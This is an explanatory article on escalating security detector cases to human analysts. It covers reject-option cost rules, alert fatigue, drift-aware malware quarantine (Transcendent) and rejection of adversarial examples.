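# When an automated security detector should hand a case to a human analyst

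## Detectors, analysts and the cost of handing over a case

An automated security detector is a model or a rule that scores how likely an input is to be an attack. The input may be a downloaded file, an email, a card payment, a login, or a command that a program wants to run. Mail providers, banks and corporate security teams use detectors because they handle far more inputs than people could review. Most also employ people to examine some cases by hand. These people's job titles range from fraud investigator to content moderator, but their work is similar enough to call them all analysts.

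Escalation means sending a case to an analyst instead of resolving it automatically. This is often the cautious choice, but a review takes time, analysts make mistakes, and each case in the queue delays the ones behind it. Whoever sets up a detector therefore has to decide which cases to escalate. That decision depends on how likely an attack is, how serious each kind of mistake would be, and how good the analysts are.

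### Three actions and two kinds of error

Suppose a company's detector reads each incoming message and outputs p, the probability that the message is an attack. If the detector is well calibrated, about two in a hundred messages scored p = 0.02 are attacks. The company can pass each message to the recipient, block it, or escalate it to an analyst.

A false positive is a harmless input treated as an attack, and a false negative, or missed attack, is an attack treated as harmless. The harm from a false positive depends on whether the machine blocks the input or sends it to an analyst. If the machine blocks a genuine invoice, a supplier goes unpaid, but if an analyst reviews and releases the invoice, the company loses only a few minutes of work.

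Two ratios describe a detector's performance. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks. A detector that faces 100 attacks, and flags 90 of them along with 60 harmless messages, has a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%. Lowering the score at which it flags a case will catch more of the attacks but usually also produce more false positives.

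### The reject option

The idea of a classifier that declines to answer is older than computer security. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a paper on machines that read printed characters, such as magnetic-ink numerals on bank cheques. Agrawala (1977) reprinted it with Chow's 1970 sequel in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Worn print and electrical noise distort the signal from the reading head, so some signals fit two characters about equally well. Chow added rejection to the machine's possible outputs and assigned a penalty to every outcome. A misreading carries a larger penalty than a rejection, and a rejection carries a larger one than a correct reading. Penalties can also differ between misreadings, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. The best machine calculates the expected penalty of each output and picks the output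 with the lowest.

The 1970 paper stated the rule in the form that people still use. The machine finds the most probable label and gives it only if its probability is at least 1 − t, where t is the penalty for a rejection on a scale from 0 for a correct reading to 1 for an error. Rejected characters go to "rescan or manual inspection". Chow also showed that as a machine rejects more, each additional rejection removes fewer errors, because the machine throws out correct readings too. At threshold t, an additional rejection removes t errors on average. Ten more rejections remove about four errors when t is 0.4, but only half an error when t is 0.05.

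*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two classes, which is especially simple. If the penalty for a rejection is c, the classifier should reject whenever the probability of the positive class lies between c and 1 − c. For c = 0.2, that means between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, the exact probability doesn't affect the decision, since 88% and 96% lead to the same label.

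The cost c has to lie between 0 and 1/2. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) point out in *ATRO* that at 1/2 or more there is no reason to reject, because a coin toss would do at least as well, while at 0 the classifier can reject everything. Heinzler (2025) makes a similar point in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* about programs that learn from a stream of data, which could avoid mistakes trivially by always abstaining if there were no penalty. Heinzler penalizes abstaining on ordinary inputs but not on inputs inserted by an adversary. A security team has to count the cost in both cases, because an analyst spends at least as long on a real attack as on a harmless message.

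Rejection means only that the classifier does not label the case. The system might then escalate it to an analyst, run a slower scan, or block by default.

### When a review is worth its cost

The simplest form of Chow's rule needs two changes before it suits a security team. A missed attack usually does far more harm than a wrongly blocked message, so the two errors need separate weights. Analysts also make mistakes, so the rule can't assume that they decide every case correctly.

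Let M be the cost of a missed attack, B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless input, and R the cost of a review. Let m be the analyst's miss rate, the share of escalated attacks that the analyst releases, and let f be the analyst's false-alarm rate, the share of escalated harmless inputs that the analyst blocks. The expected costs are then:

- Passing: pM
- Blocking: (1 − p)B
- Escalating: R + pmM + (1 − p)fB

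When the detector decides a case itself, there is a loss only if it passes an attack or blocks a harmless input. Escalating always causes a loss of R, plus any loss from the analyst making either of the same errors.

Escalation beats passing when R + pmM + (1 − p)fB is less than pM. Gathering the terms in p on one side gives

p > (R + fB) / ((1 − m)M + fB).

The same steps for blocking give

p < ((1 − f)B − R) / ((1 − f)B + mM).

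The range between these two limits is the escalation band. The machine should pass an input that falls below the band and block one that falls above it. If both errors cost 1, a review costs c and the analyst is perfect, the limits become c and 1 − c, as in Chow's rule.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Suppose a field is correct with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c, and a fraction r of reviewed fields are still wrong afterwards. Reviewing the field is then better than accepting it only if q < 1 − r − c/L. Once r + c/L reaches 1, review is never worthwhile, however doubtful the field. Because errors in different fields have different consequences, no single confidence threshold suits every field. The same applies to security, where a login to the payroll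 server and a login to a test machine may have the same score but call for different treatment.

Suppose a missed attack (M) costs 10,000, a wrongly blocked input (B) costs 200 and a review costs 20, in any currency. Without analysts, the detector should block any input whose probability of being an attack is above B/(M + B), or about 2%, because a miss is fifty times as expensive as a false block. With a perfect analyst, it should escalate inputs with a probability between 0.2% and 90%, which covers nearly everything that is not obviously harmless or obviously hostile.

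Now let the analyst miss 30% of attacks and block 10% of harmless inputs. The band shrinks to between about 0.6% and 5%.

| Analyst's miss rate | Analyst's false-alarm rate | Escalate from | Escalate up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.20% | 90% |
| 0% | 10% | 0.40% | 89% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.20% | 60% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.21% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.44% | 14% |
| 30% | 10% | 0.57% | 5.0% |

### Why the analyst's misses weigh so heavily

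The miss rate causes almost all of the shrinkage. A miss rate of just 1% lowers the upper limit from 90% to 60%, while a false-alarm rate of 10% on its own barely changes it.

This is because the machine can already stop every high-scoring attack by blocking it, and handing the case to a person gives the attack another chance to get through. Take a message with p = 10%. Blocking it costs 180 on average, because there is a 90% chance of losing a harmless message worth 200. A perfect analyst would save the harmless messages and bring the average down to 20, the cost of the review. The analyst who misses 30% of attacks raises it to 338. Of that, 300 comes from the 3% chance of releasing an attack, which would cost 10,000.

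By the same formulas, there is a band where escalation is useful only if R is less than (1 − m − f) × MB/(M + B). In the example, MB/(M + B) is about 196, so with the weaker analyst R must be below about 118. If m and f add up to 1, the analyst blocks attacks and harmless inputs equally often, so the verdict carries no information and escalation gains nothing even if R is zero.

A team can lower m by telling its analysts to block when in doubt, but this raises f. Whether the trade helps depends on the score, p. At p = 2%, a percentage point of either rate does about the same harm. At 5%, a point of m does more than two and a half times as much harm as a point of f, so an analyst handling cases near the top of the band should lean towards blocking.

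The miss rate of 30% is invented, though experiments on phishing triage and on permission prompts in a coding agent have measured how often real reviewers miss attacks. The formulas also ignore that m and f are not fixed for a given person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists complications that a practical version may have to include, such as differences in skill between reviewers, delay in the queue, and errors that reviewers introduce. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking, is another, and it makes the analyst most likely to err on the cases the detector got wrong.

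Workload also matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who reviews the actions of AI agents and becomes less reliable as the load grows. It weights a missed dangerous action at fifty times a false alarm, the same ratio as in the example above. This pushes the rule with the lowest expected loss towards escalating everything, which also wears the reviewer out. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike real ones, so the paper treats its figures for dangerous actions that get through as lower bounds. All of its experiments use the same 125 actions, so the numbers deserve little weight. The feedback it describes is still plausible and fits the cost rule. If a wider band raises the analysts' miss rate from 10% to 30%, the upper limit ought to fall from 14% to 5%, and the band that caused the overload is no longer the right one.

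### Rare attacks and crowded queues

So far the example has taken one message at a time. The trouble with most detectors appears when someone adds up the day.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. It starts with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that gives the right answer for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive outnumber the sick by a hundred to one. The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually positive, and people tend to leave it out when they judge such odds by intuition.

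Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a few dozen workstations and a single security officer. It produces a million log records a day, 20 of them hostile, because two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each. Even a detector that catches every intrusion must keep its false-positive rate to one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, so the false-positive rate matters much more than recall. With a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

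Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention well before that point. This was a judgement based on evidence from operators in power stations and paper mills and on large ships. No one had yet tested it experimentally in computer security.

The numbers are worse at the scale of a large company. If a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens a million events a day, 100 of them attacks, it flags 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless events, so its precision is just under 1%. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing all 10,098 takes 1,683 hours, or the full working day of about 210 analysts.

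Suppose the company can manage 500 reviews a day. If the analysts pick alerts at random, they will find about five of the 99 flagged attacks. To fit every alert into the 500 while still flagging all 99 attacks, the detector can raise at most 401 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.04%, which is 25 times lower than before. Four out of five alerts would still be false. Raising the alert threshold is the easy way to reach that rate, but the detector will then normally miss some attacks.

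*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack, compared with about one in 100 at the invented company. The survey describes Axelsson's constraint as still a main driver of alert fatigue, which it defines by measurable signs: too many false positives, too many alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, or too large a drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Analysts under this pressure start to suppress whole categories of alerts or skim the queue by severity rating, and an attacker can hide among the alerts they don't examine.

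Limited capacity also changes how to read the cost rule. The average alert at the invented company has a p of about 1%, which lies inside even the weaker analyst's narrow band. Passing it costs about 98 and reviewing it about 69, so on cost alone the company should review an average alert, but it cannot review 10,098 of them a day. Once the queue is full, a review costs 20 plus whatever the analyst would have saved on another case.

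The analysts should then take the cases where a review saves most. With the weaker analyst, a review saves about 30 at p = 1%, about 96 at 2%, and only 33 at 4%. The saving peaks where passing and blocking cost the same, because the machine does worst on its own there. Putting the highest scores at the top of the queue would spend scarce analyst hours on cases that the machine could block at lower cost. Some detectors, however, only report things that have already happened, so there is nothing left to block. The choice is then between reviewing and ignoring, and the highest scores should come first.

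The method in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) chooses the pair of lower and upper thresholds that yields the most correct decisions while keeping the expected number of reviews within a fixed limit. It is less useful to a security team because it assumes that reviewers never err and gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm. With equal weights, the machine's natural dividing line is 50%, far above the 2% in the example. The framework does allow a version that weights the two errors differently.

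Another response is to change when the team acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, but that ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

### Uncertain, suspicious, or worth a review

Sending analysts the cases that the model is unsure about can fail badly in security. Designers often describe escalation this way, and it is right under the simple form of Chow's rule, where all mistakes are equally serious.

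Under the costs used above, and with the analyst who misses 30% of attacks, the machine should block a message with p = 50%, because blocking costs 100 and a review costs 1,530, even though the model is about as uncertain as it can be. It should also block a message with p = 95%, because blocking costs 10, which is less than even a perfect review would cost. Of the three messages compared here, one with p = 2% most deserves an analyst, although the model is 98% confident that it is harmless and a rule based on confidence alone would let it through.

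*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two forms of uncertainty, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when it falls in a region where the model cannot recover the right answer. The classes may overlap there, perhaps because the data lack the feature that would tell them apart, or the model may be too simple for the true pattern. More training data will not necessarily help in either case. An input is novel when it differs so much from the training data that the model has to extrapolate.

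When an input is ambiguous, a review is useful only if the analyst can find out something the model could not. For example, an email announcing a supplier's new bank account may read the same whether the supplier or a thief wrote it. An analyst can settle the question by phoning the supplier, but rereading the email leaves the analyst guessing too. The rates m and f therefore depend on the kind of case as much as on the analyst. In a related approach called learning to defer, engineers train a model to choose between its own answer and a given human's, taking that human's errors into account.

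Novelty makes p itself unreliable. A score of 0.1% may mean very little for a kind of file that the model has never seen. Novelty also doesn't establish that a file is suspicious, since a new accounting program can be harmless while a well-known virus is still dangerous. Hendrickx and colleagues list several sources of novel inputs, including gaps in the training data, broken sensors, gradual change in the world, and examples built to mislead the classifier.

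Novelty and ambiguity tend to need different checks. A filter that sits in front of the model and compares each input with the training data can detect novelty, but it usually cannot detect ambiguity because it does not use the model's prediction. A check on the model's confidence can detect ambiguity, but it is only as good as the confidence measure. Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

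Good estimates are especially hard to get in security because the lower limit of the band is such a small probability. In the example, it is 0.2% with a perfect analyst and 0.57% with the weaker one, or two attacks versus about six in a thousand inputs. To tell these rates apart with any confidence, a team would need several thousand reliably labeled inputs with nearly the same score, and that sample would contain only past attacks.

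## Malware classifiers that quarantine unfamiliar files

A malware classifier learns from files that people or antivirus products have already labeled, but it has to judge files written later. Malware authors keep changing their code, often in response to detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), they often upload early versions of a program to public services such as VirusTotal, which runs dozens of antivirus products on each file, and revise the code until none of them flags it. By the time the program reaches its victims, it may have little in common with the malware in the training data.

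Strictly speaking, concept drift is a change in how a file's features relate to its correct label, as when a new malware family looks just like harmless apps in every feature the classifier measures. Security researchers also use the term when certain features, or malware as a whole, become more or less common, because it is hard to tell which of these changes caused an error.

It is hard to design features that never drift, partly because some behavior is malicious only in context. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Transcending TRANSCEND*. Reading the phone's contacts, for example, is normal for a messaging app but suspicious for a torch app. The researchers therefore expect the classifier to decay, and their system, Transcendent, tries to pick out the files the classifier is likely to get wrong and quarantines them until an analyst examines them.

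### Why confidence can stay high

A classifier's confidence can be high on files unlike anything in its training data, so low confidence alone won't identify every doubtful file. Drebin, the Android classifier in the main Transcendent experiments, checks an app for a long list of components such as permissions and web addresses. Each component has a weight that counts towards "malicious" or "harmless", and the sum of the weights places the app on one side of a boundary. The classifier's confidence increases with the app's distance from that boundary.

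A new banking trojan might request the same permissions as popular harmless apps and send stolen passwords to a server that did not exist when Drebin was trained. Drebin has no weight for the server's address, so the address adds nothing to the sum. The familiar permissions push the total well into the harmless range, and Drebin classifies the trojan as harmless with high confidence. Converting the total into a probability doesn't help, because the probabilities of the two classes must add up to 100%. A file that resembles neither class can still get 95% for one of them.

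### From a distance to a p-value

Transcendent builds on Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017. Both use statistics from conformal prediction, a technique that guarantees error rates for predictions as long as new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Drift breaks that condition, so Transcend uses the statistics to look for signs of drift and leaves the prediction to the ordinary classifier.

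The first step is to compute a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly a file fits a class. The formula depends on the classifier. For a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, the score can be the share of trees that disagree with the verdict. For Drebin, it is the negative of the app's distance from the boundary, so apps close to the boundary get the highest scores.

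The score means little by itself, so the second step compares it with the scores of calibration files, which have known labels and were not used to train the classifier. The p-value is the share of calibration files in the predicted class whose nonconformity score is at least as high as the new file's.

Suppose ten harmless calibration apps lie 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.4 from the boundary. A new app lies 0.6 from the boundary on the harmless side, so its score is −0.6. Only the apps at 0.2 and 0.5 have scores at least that high, so the p-value is 2/10, or 0.2.

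Transcendent calls the p-value for the predicted class the file's credibility and defines confidence as 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. If the new app is classified as harmless and its p-value for "malicious" is 0.05, its confidence is 0.95. The app is a poor example of harmless software and an even poorer example of malware, so its credibility is low despite its high confidence. Low credibility is the warning sign of possible drift.

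The last step is to set a credibility threshold for each class. Barbero and colleagues tried random pairs of thresholds on the calibration files and kept the pair that gave the best F1 on the accepted files while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration files. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. If the threshold for "harmless" were 0.25, the app in the example would go into quarantine.

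This procedure can miss malware when the score is the distance from the boundary. An app at a distance of 3.0 on the harmless side would get a p-value of 1, because all ten calibration apps lie closer to the boundary, so the imagined trojan would pass with perfect credibility. With this score, Transcendent can catch drifting malware only if it lands fairly close to the boundary. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of rejection depends on the nonconformity score.

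### Five years of Android apps

Transcend's original evaluation merged two collections of apps, which probably made the drift easier to spot. Barbero and colleagues used a single collection, AndroZoo, from which they took 232,848 harmless apps and 26,387 malicious ones from 2014 to 2018. They trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps, then tested on the rest month by month without retraining.

The original version of the method retrains the classifier once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time. Three new versions require less computation. The fastest sets aside a single calibration set and took 11.5 hours. Another divides the training data into ten parts, calibrates on each in turn, and accepts a prediction only if a majority of the ten resulting models accept it. The third approximates the original by leaving out examples in batches.

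The table shows F1 averaged over the 48 test months.

| Version | All files, no rejection | Accepted files | Rejected files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Batches | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Ten parts with a vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. With rejection, the first two versions of Transcendent kept F1 on accepted files above 0.8 for two years. Thresholds on the classifier's output probabilities did far worse, raising F1 from 0.46 to 0.53 at best and slightly lowering it with a single calibration set. Transcendent also beat probability thresholds on Windows programs and PDF files.

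The F1 scores of zero in the last column show only that the classifier would have caught none of the malware in quarantine. The paper takes them to mean that the classifier would have got every rejected file wrong, but F1 ignores harmless files that a classifier correctly passes. The quarantine could have held any number of them, each taking up an analyst's time unnecessarily.

### Files per analyst per day

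Transcendent rejected an average of 26.45 apps a day, roughly a fifth of all incoming apps. The rejection rate began near the 15% target, about 20 apps a day in this dataset, and rose each year as the classifier aged.

Barbero and colleagues compare this with a capacity of 80 files a day for an average company. They take that figure from Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), who use it as the review budget in the main experiments of *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*. Whether 26 files is a light load depends on how long each review takes. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) cite a finding that professionals often classify a file in under 30 seconds from an automated report. At that speed, one analyst could clear the day's quarantine in under 13 minutes. But *Network-based Analysis and Classification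 of Malware using Behavioral Artifacts Ordering* (2019) reports that analysts at the internet company Verisign needed an average of ten hours or more to characterize a previously unseen sample by hand. At that rate, 26 files a day would require at least 33 analysts working eight-hour days.

The dataset is also small compared with what a security company receives. Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2019) report in *A close look at a daily dataset of malware samples* that a company receives more than a million unique files a day. If a classifier quarantined a fifth of them, reviewing each for just 30 seconds would take about 208 analysts working eight-hour days. Companies avoid this by filtering and grouping files automatically, so only a tiny share reaches a person.

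### Did the gains hold?

The most thorough re-evaluation is *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025), which shares an author, Cavallaro, with the 2020 paper. It introduced a test framework called AURORA and applied it to ten Android classifiers and four configurations of Transcendent. The main dataset contains 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. Each classifier was trained on the first year of data, then received 400 new labels a month for retraining. A separate rejection threshold was set with a target of 400 apps a month, about 12% of arrivals.

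Transcendent still helped, but much less than in 2020, when the best version roughly doubled F1, to 95%. Rejection raised F1 on accepted apps by only 6 to 7 percentage points, and the best configuration went from 38.4% to 45.4%. The two tests are not directly comparable, because AURORA rejects about half as large a share of apps and sets its thresholds from recent unlabeled scores instead of labeled calibration files. Even so, an F1 of 45% on accepted apps is too low to rely on, and the classifiers had the advantage of monthly retraining with labels that were always immediate and correct.

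Most other confidence measures did worse. Rejection lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the sixteen scores tested. F1 fell 7.4 points when a neural-network version of Drebin rejected apps based on its own confidence, but rose 7 points with the best Transcendent configuration, which was built on the same type of network. F1 falls when a score withholds mainly borderline detections, because this removes correct detections from the accepted set faster than it removes errors. Transcendent compares each app only with its predicted class, which probably changes the mix of apps it withholds. The withheld detections would still reach an analyst, and Herzog and colleagues caution that F1 on accepted apps does not measure the outcome after review.

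A more direct test is how many of the classifier's errors an analyst would see. If analysts examined the 400 most uncertain apps each month, they would find at most 31% of that month's errors, or between 25% and 27% using Transcendent's scores. Picking apps at random would find about 12%, so the scores help, but analysts would still miss at least two thirds of the errors. With one older score, which measures an app's distance from the center of each class, 17% of the most confident 1% of predictions were wrong, about twice the average error rate.

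Transcendent also became worse over time at telling wrong predictions from right ones. For the best configuration, the chance that a wrong prediction was rated more uncertain than a right one fell from 71% in the first six months to 61% in the last six. Random ratings would give 50%. For the plain network, the chance fell from 72% to 65%.

Results depend heavily on the choice of data. On the 2014–2018 apps from the Transcendent study, Herzog and colleagues found that the leading classifiers reached an F1 of 83% to 90% with monthly retraining, and rejection improved all four Transcendent configurations. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports striking differences in performance between two Android datasets that cover the same period. The 2020 gains were real on their own data, but a company can't assume that it will get them on its own files. None of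 these tests used files built to defeat the rejection rule, which would be a harder test.

### How good the analysts' labels are

Quarantine helps only if analysts label the files correctly and soon enough. Aonzo and colleagues tested labeling accuracy with an online game that asked 38 experts, most of them working in industry, to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and 9 harmless. Players started with an empty report for each program and spent points to reveal parts of it, such as the program's network traffic or the files it changed.

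The experts averaged 80% correct and took 29 minutes. None got all 20 right, and those with more years of experience did not do better. On average they misjudged 1.7 of the malicious programs and 2.3 of the harmless ones, a miss rate of about 15% and a false-alarm rate of about 26%. Under the costs used in the previous section, review by such analysts would be worthwhile only for files with a 0.8% to 7.6% chance of being malicious.

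More than 60% of the experts got the same three programs wrong. One was a virus that infects other files, so its report may have mixed harmless and malicious behavior. Another was part of a video game, and video games often disguise their code much as malware does. The third was a harmless shortcut tool that intercepts keystrokes, as a password stealer would.

Analysts can probably do better at work than they did in the game, because the game charged for information, set a time limit and hid most of the antivirus results. But quarantined files tend to be difficult, and a second opinion helps little when most experts make the same mistake.

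Labels also arrive late. Many companies and researchers rely on the combined verdicts of antivirus products, and *SEED* (2026) cites studies showing that these can take weeks to several months to settle. Among the files in Miller and colleagues' data that VirusTotal scanned more than once, about 30% gained at least five detections between their first and last scans, while only 0.25% lost that many, so early labels tend to mark malware as harmless. *ActDroid* (2024) found that realistic delays reduced the best accuracy of continuously updated Android classifiers to about 91%, and that choosing carefully which apps to learn from brought it back up to 96%.

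### How labels feed retraining

An analyst's review can decide what happens to a file and also improve the classifier. *DRMD* (2025) distinguishes rejection, which keeps the classifier from acting on files it would probably misjudge, from active learning, which picks the files whose labels will improve it most. The two often use the same uncertainty scores, but the best files to quarantine are not always the most useful for training.

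Miller and colleagues built a system of this kind and tested it on 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years. Each week it prepares labels for a new classifier in the following way:

1. If antivirus products agree that a file is malicious, it gets that label.
2. If they don't flag it but the current classifier gives it a very high score, it also gets the label "malicious".
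3. Of the remaining files, the ones with the highest scores go to a reviewer until the budget runs out.
4. Everything left over gets the label "harmless".

Without reviewers, the system caught 72% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Ten reviews a day raised this to 77%, and 80 a day to 89%. Sending reviewers the highest-scoring files worked better than sending those closest to the decision boundary, by 17 percentage points. Unreviewed files count as harmless, so a review changes the training data only if it uncovers malware.

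The reviewer of these files was simulated and gave the label that antivirus products had settled on at least eight months after each file first appeared. Miller and colleagues also tried a less reliable simulated reviewer, which recognized 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, and detection was 82%. The experts in the game recognized less malware than this second reviewer and wrongly flagged more harmless files.

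Labeling mistakes can also persist beyond the week they enter the system. Many classifiers keep a store of old examples and train on them repeatedly so that they still recognize earlier malware. *SEED* found that wrong labels in this store significantly degrade performance, because each round of training repeats the error.

### When the queue outgrows the experts

The number of quarantined files is hard to control because drift changes the scores. In one of Herzog and colleagues' tests, a threshold on the least stable score was meant to produce 400 reviews a month but produced anywhere from 33 to 2,216, even though it was recalibrated monthly on recent data. Most of the other scores led to somewhat fewer reviews than intended, which leaves analysts idle while errors get through.

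A company with too many files in quarantine can leave them there, which blocks harmless software until the queue clears, or release them unexamined. A less visible problem arises in the system of Miller and colleagues, which labels files beyond the review budget "harmless". Any malware among them then trains the next classifier to pass similar files.

Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, measured what happens when labels are delayed in a queue. They divided a stream of Android apps into 250 periods and counted each undetected malicious app again in every period until the classifier caught it, because it remained a threat to users. Retraining whenever drift appeared cut this exposure by about half. With one common drift detector, a delay of 81 periods, about a third of the stream, raised exposure by 50% compared with immediate labels. With longer delays, retraining was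 no better than never updating the classifier.

They recovered part of the loss by using provisional labels from a second classifier until the real ones arrived, which lowered exposure by about 30% on average. *ADAPT* (2025) also trains on machine-made labels, and adding 50 analyst labels a month brought further, fairly modest gains. A classifier that trains on its own labels can end up training on its own mistakes. When Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself with its own predictions, its performance held steady for most of two years, then deteriorated over the last four months as wrong labels accumulated.

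*SEED* avoids this problem by waiting for better labels. It keeps doubtful new files out of its store for one, three or eleven months so that their labels can settle, but the classifier cannot rehearse the newest malware during that time.

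## Classifiers that refuse to label manipulated images and text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A few stickers on a stop sign may cause an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign. New malware can confuse a classifier just by being unfamiliar, but someone making an adversarial example searches for a change that produces the wrong label.

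Classifiers that label manipulated inputs correctly are hard to build, so many researchers have tried to build ones that refuse to label them, which looks easier. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argue that a classifier can be safe without finding the right label, as long as it detects when it is too uncertain to give one. A self-driving car that is uncertain about an object could prompt a human to take over, and a diagnostic program could request more tests. In security, the classifier would reject a manipulated file or message and the system would escalate it to an analyst. This works only if the classifier can identify the inputs that would fool it and the analyst labels them more accurately.

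### Robust risk with and without rejection

How well a classifier withstands an attack depends on how much the attacker can change the input. Researchers usually set a limit, ε, on the distance between the original and the changed version. For a photo, the distance might be the largest change to any pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker can make every pixel up to 8 steps lighter or darker, which people barely notice.

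The robust risk is the share of inputs on which an attacker with this limit can make the classifier fail. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines failure on an input x with correct label y in two ways:

- Without rejection, the classifier fails if any input within ε of x, including x itself, gets a label other than y.
- With rejection, it fails if x itself gets a wrong label or a rejection, or if any input within ε of x gets a wrong label.

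A classifier with a reject option may reject changed inputs without penalty, but not original ones. Otherwise it could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### Why rejection is nearly as hard as classification

The second definition looks much easier to satisfy, since the classifier only has to avoid wrong answers. Tramèr proved that the advantage is limited. From any classifier D that can reject and withstands changes of up to ε, one can build a classifier C that always answers and withstands changes of up to ε/2. Given an input z, which an attacker may have changed, C works like this:

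1. Run D on z. If D gives a label, give the same label.
2. If D rejects z, search all the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that D does not reject, and give its label.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

Suppose D does not fail on an original input x with label y. Then D labels x correctly, and it either assigns y to or rejects every input within ε of x. If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce z, any label D gives z must be y. If D rejects z, the search will find an accepted input, because D accepts x and x lies within ε/2 of z. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x, which means D must label it y. C can therefore fail at distance ε/2 only on inputs where D fails at distance ε, so C's robust risk is no higher than D's.

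In the photo example, a classifier that can reject inputs and withstands changes of 8 steps can be turned into one that always answers and withstands changes of 4. By the same principle, an error-correcting code, which protects messages sent over noisy lines, can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

C is useless in practice because the search takes far too long. A color photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each value can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are 9^3072 photos to check, and no shortcut reliably finds the right ones for a neural network.

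The result matters because C needs no more training data than D, only more computing time when it answers. In 2022, researchers knew of no way to turn extra computing time into robustness, and the evidence suggested that a lack of data was the main obstacle. A claim that a classifier with a reject option withstands changes of up to ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim that a classifier without one withstands changes of up to ε/2. Claims about classifiers that always answer are easier to check because researchers have tested those classifiers much more thoroughly.

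Tramèr applied this check to 14 published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One method from 2019 reported 75% robust accuracy on small photos when the attacker could change an image by a distance of up to 2.9, measured across all pixels. This implies 75% at a distance of 1.45 without rejection, where the best classifier reached 30%. Another method reported good results on handwritten digits even though the attacker could change an image by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, none designed to fool both the classifier and the rejection rule. Researchers later broke several of them with stronger attacks.

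Rejection still helps, since it can double the size of the changes that a system withstands. Methods with mathematical guarantees come close to this doubling. On the same kind of small photos, the best guaranteed classifier was right for 39% under changes of up to 4 steps, and a guaranteed method with rejection reached 37% under changes of up to 8. The proof also depends on measuring changes by a true distance, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't have this property, so the result doesn't cover stickers.

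### What rejection costs

The reduction also works in the other direction. Tramèr turns a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 into one that can reject inputs and withstands changes of up to ε. The new classifier rejects any input within ε/2 of a boundary between two of the original classifier's labels. Suppose an attacker changes x by up to ε and gets a wrong label accepted. Every point within ε/2 of the changed input must then have the same wrong label, including the point halfway back to x. That point is within ε/2 of x, so the original classifier doesn't withstand changes of up to ε/2 to x.

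The new classifier also rejects some ordinary inputs because they lie close to a boundary. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs drops to the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

Laidlaw and Feizi let the width of the rejected strip vary. They define an input's margin as its distance from the nearest boundary, negative if the classifier gets the input wrong. If the classifier rejects everything within γ of a boundary, its error on ordinary inputs is the share with a margin below γ. Under an attack that can move an input by up to ε, its error is at most the share with a margin below ε − γ. If ε is 8 steps and there is no strip, the two cutoffs are 0 and 8. A strip of 2 steps changes them to 2 and 6. At 4 steps both cutoffs are 4, and the result is Tramèr's construction.

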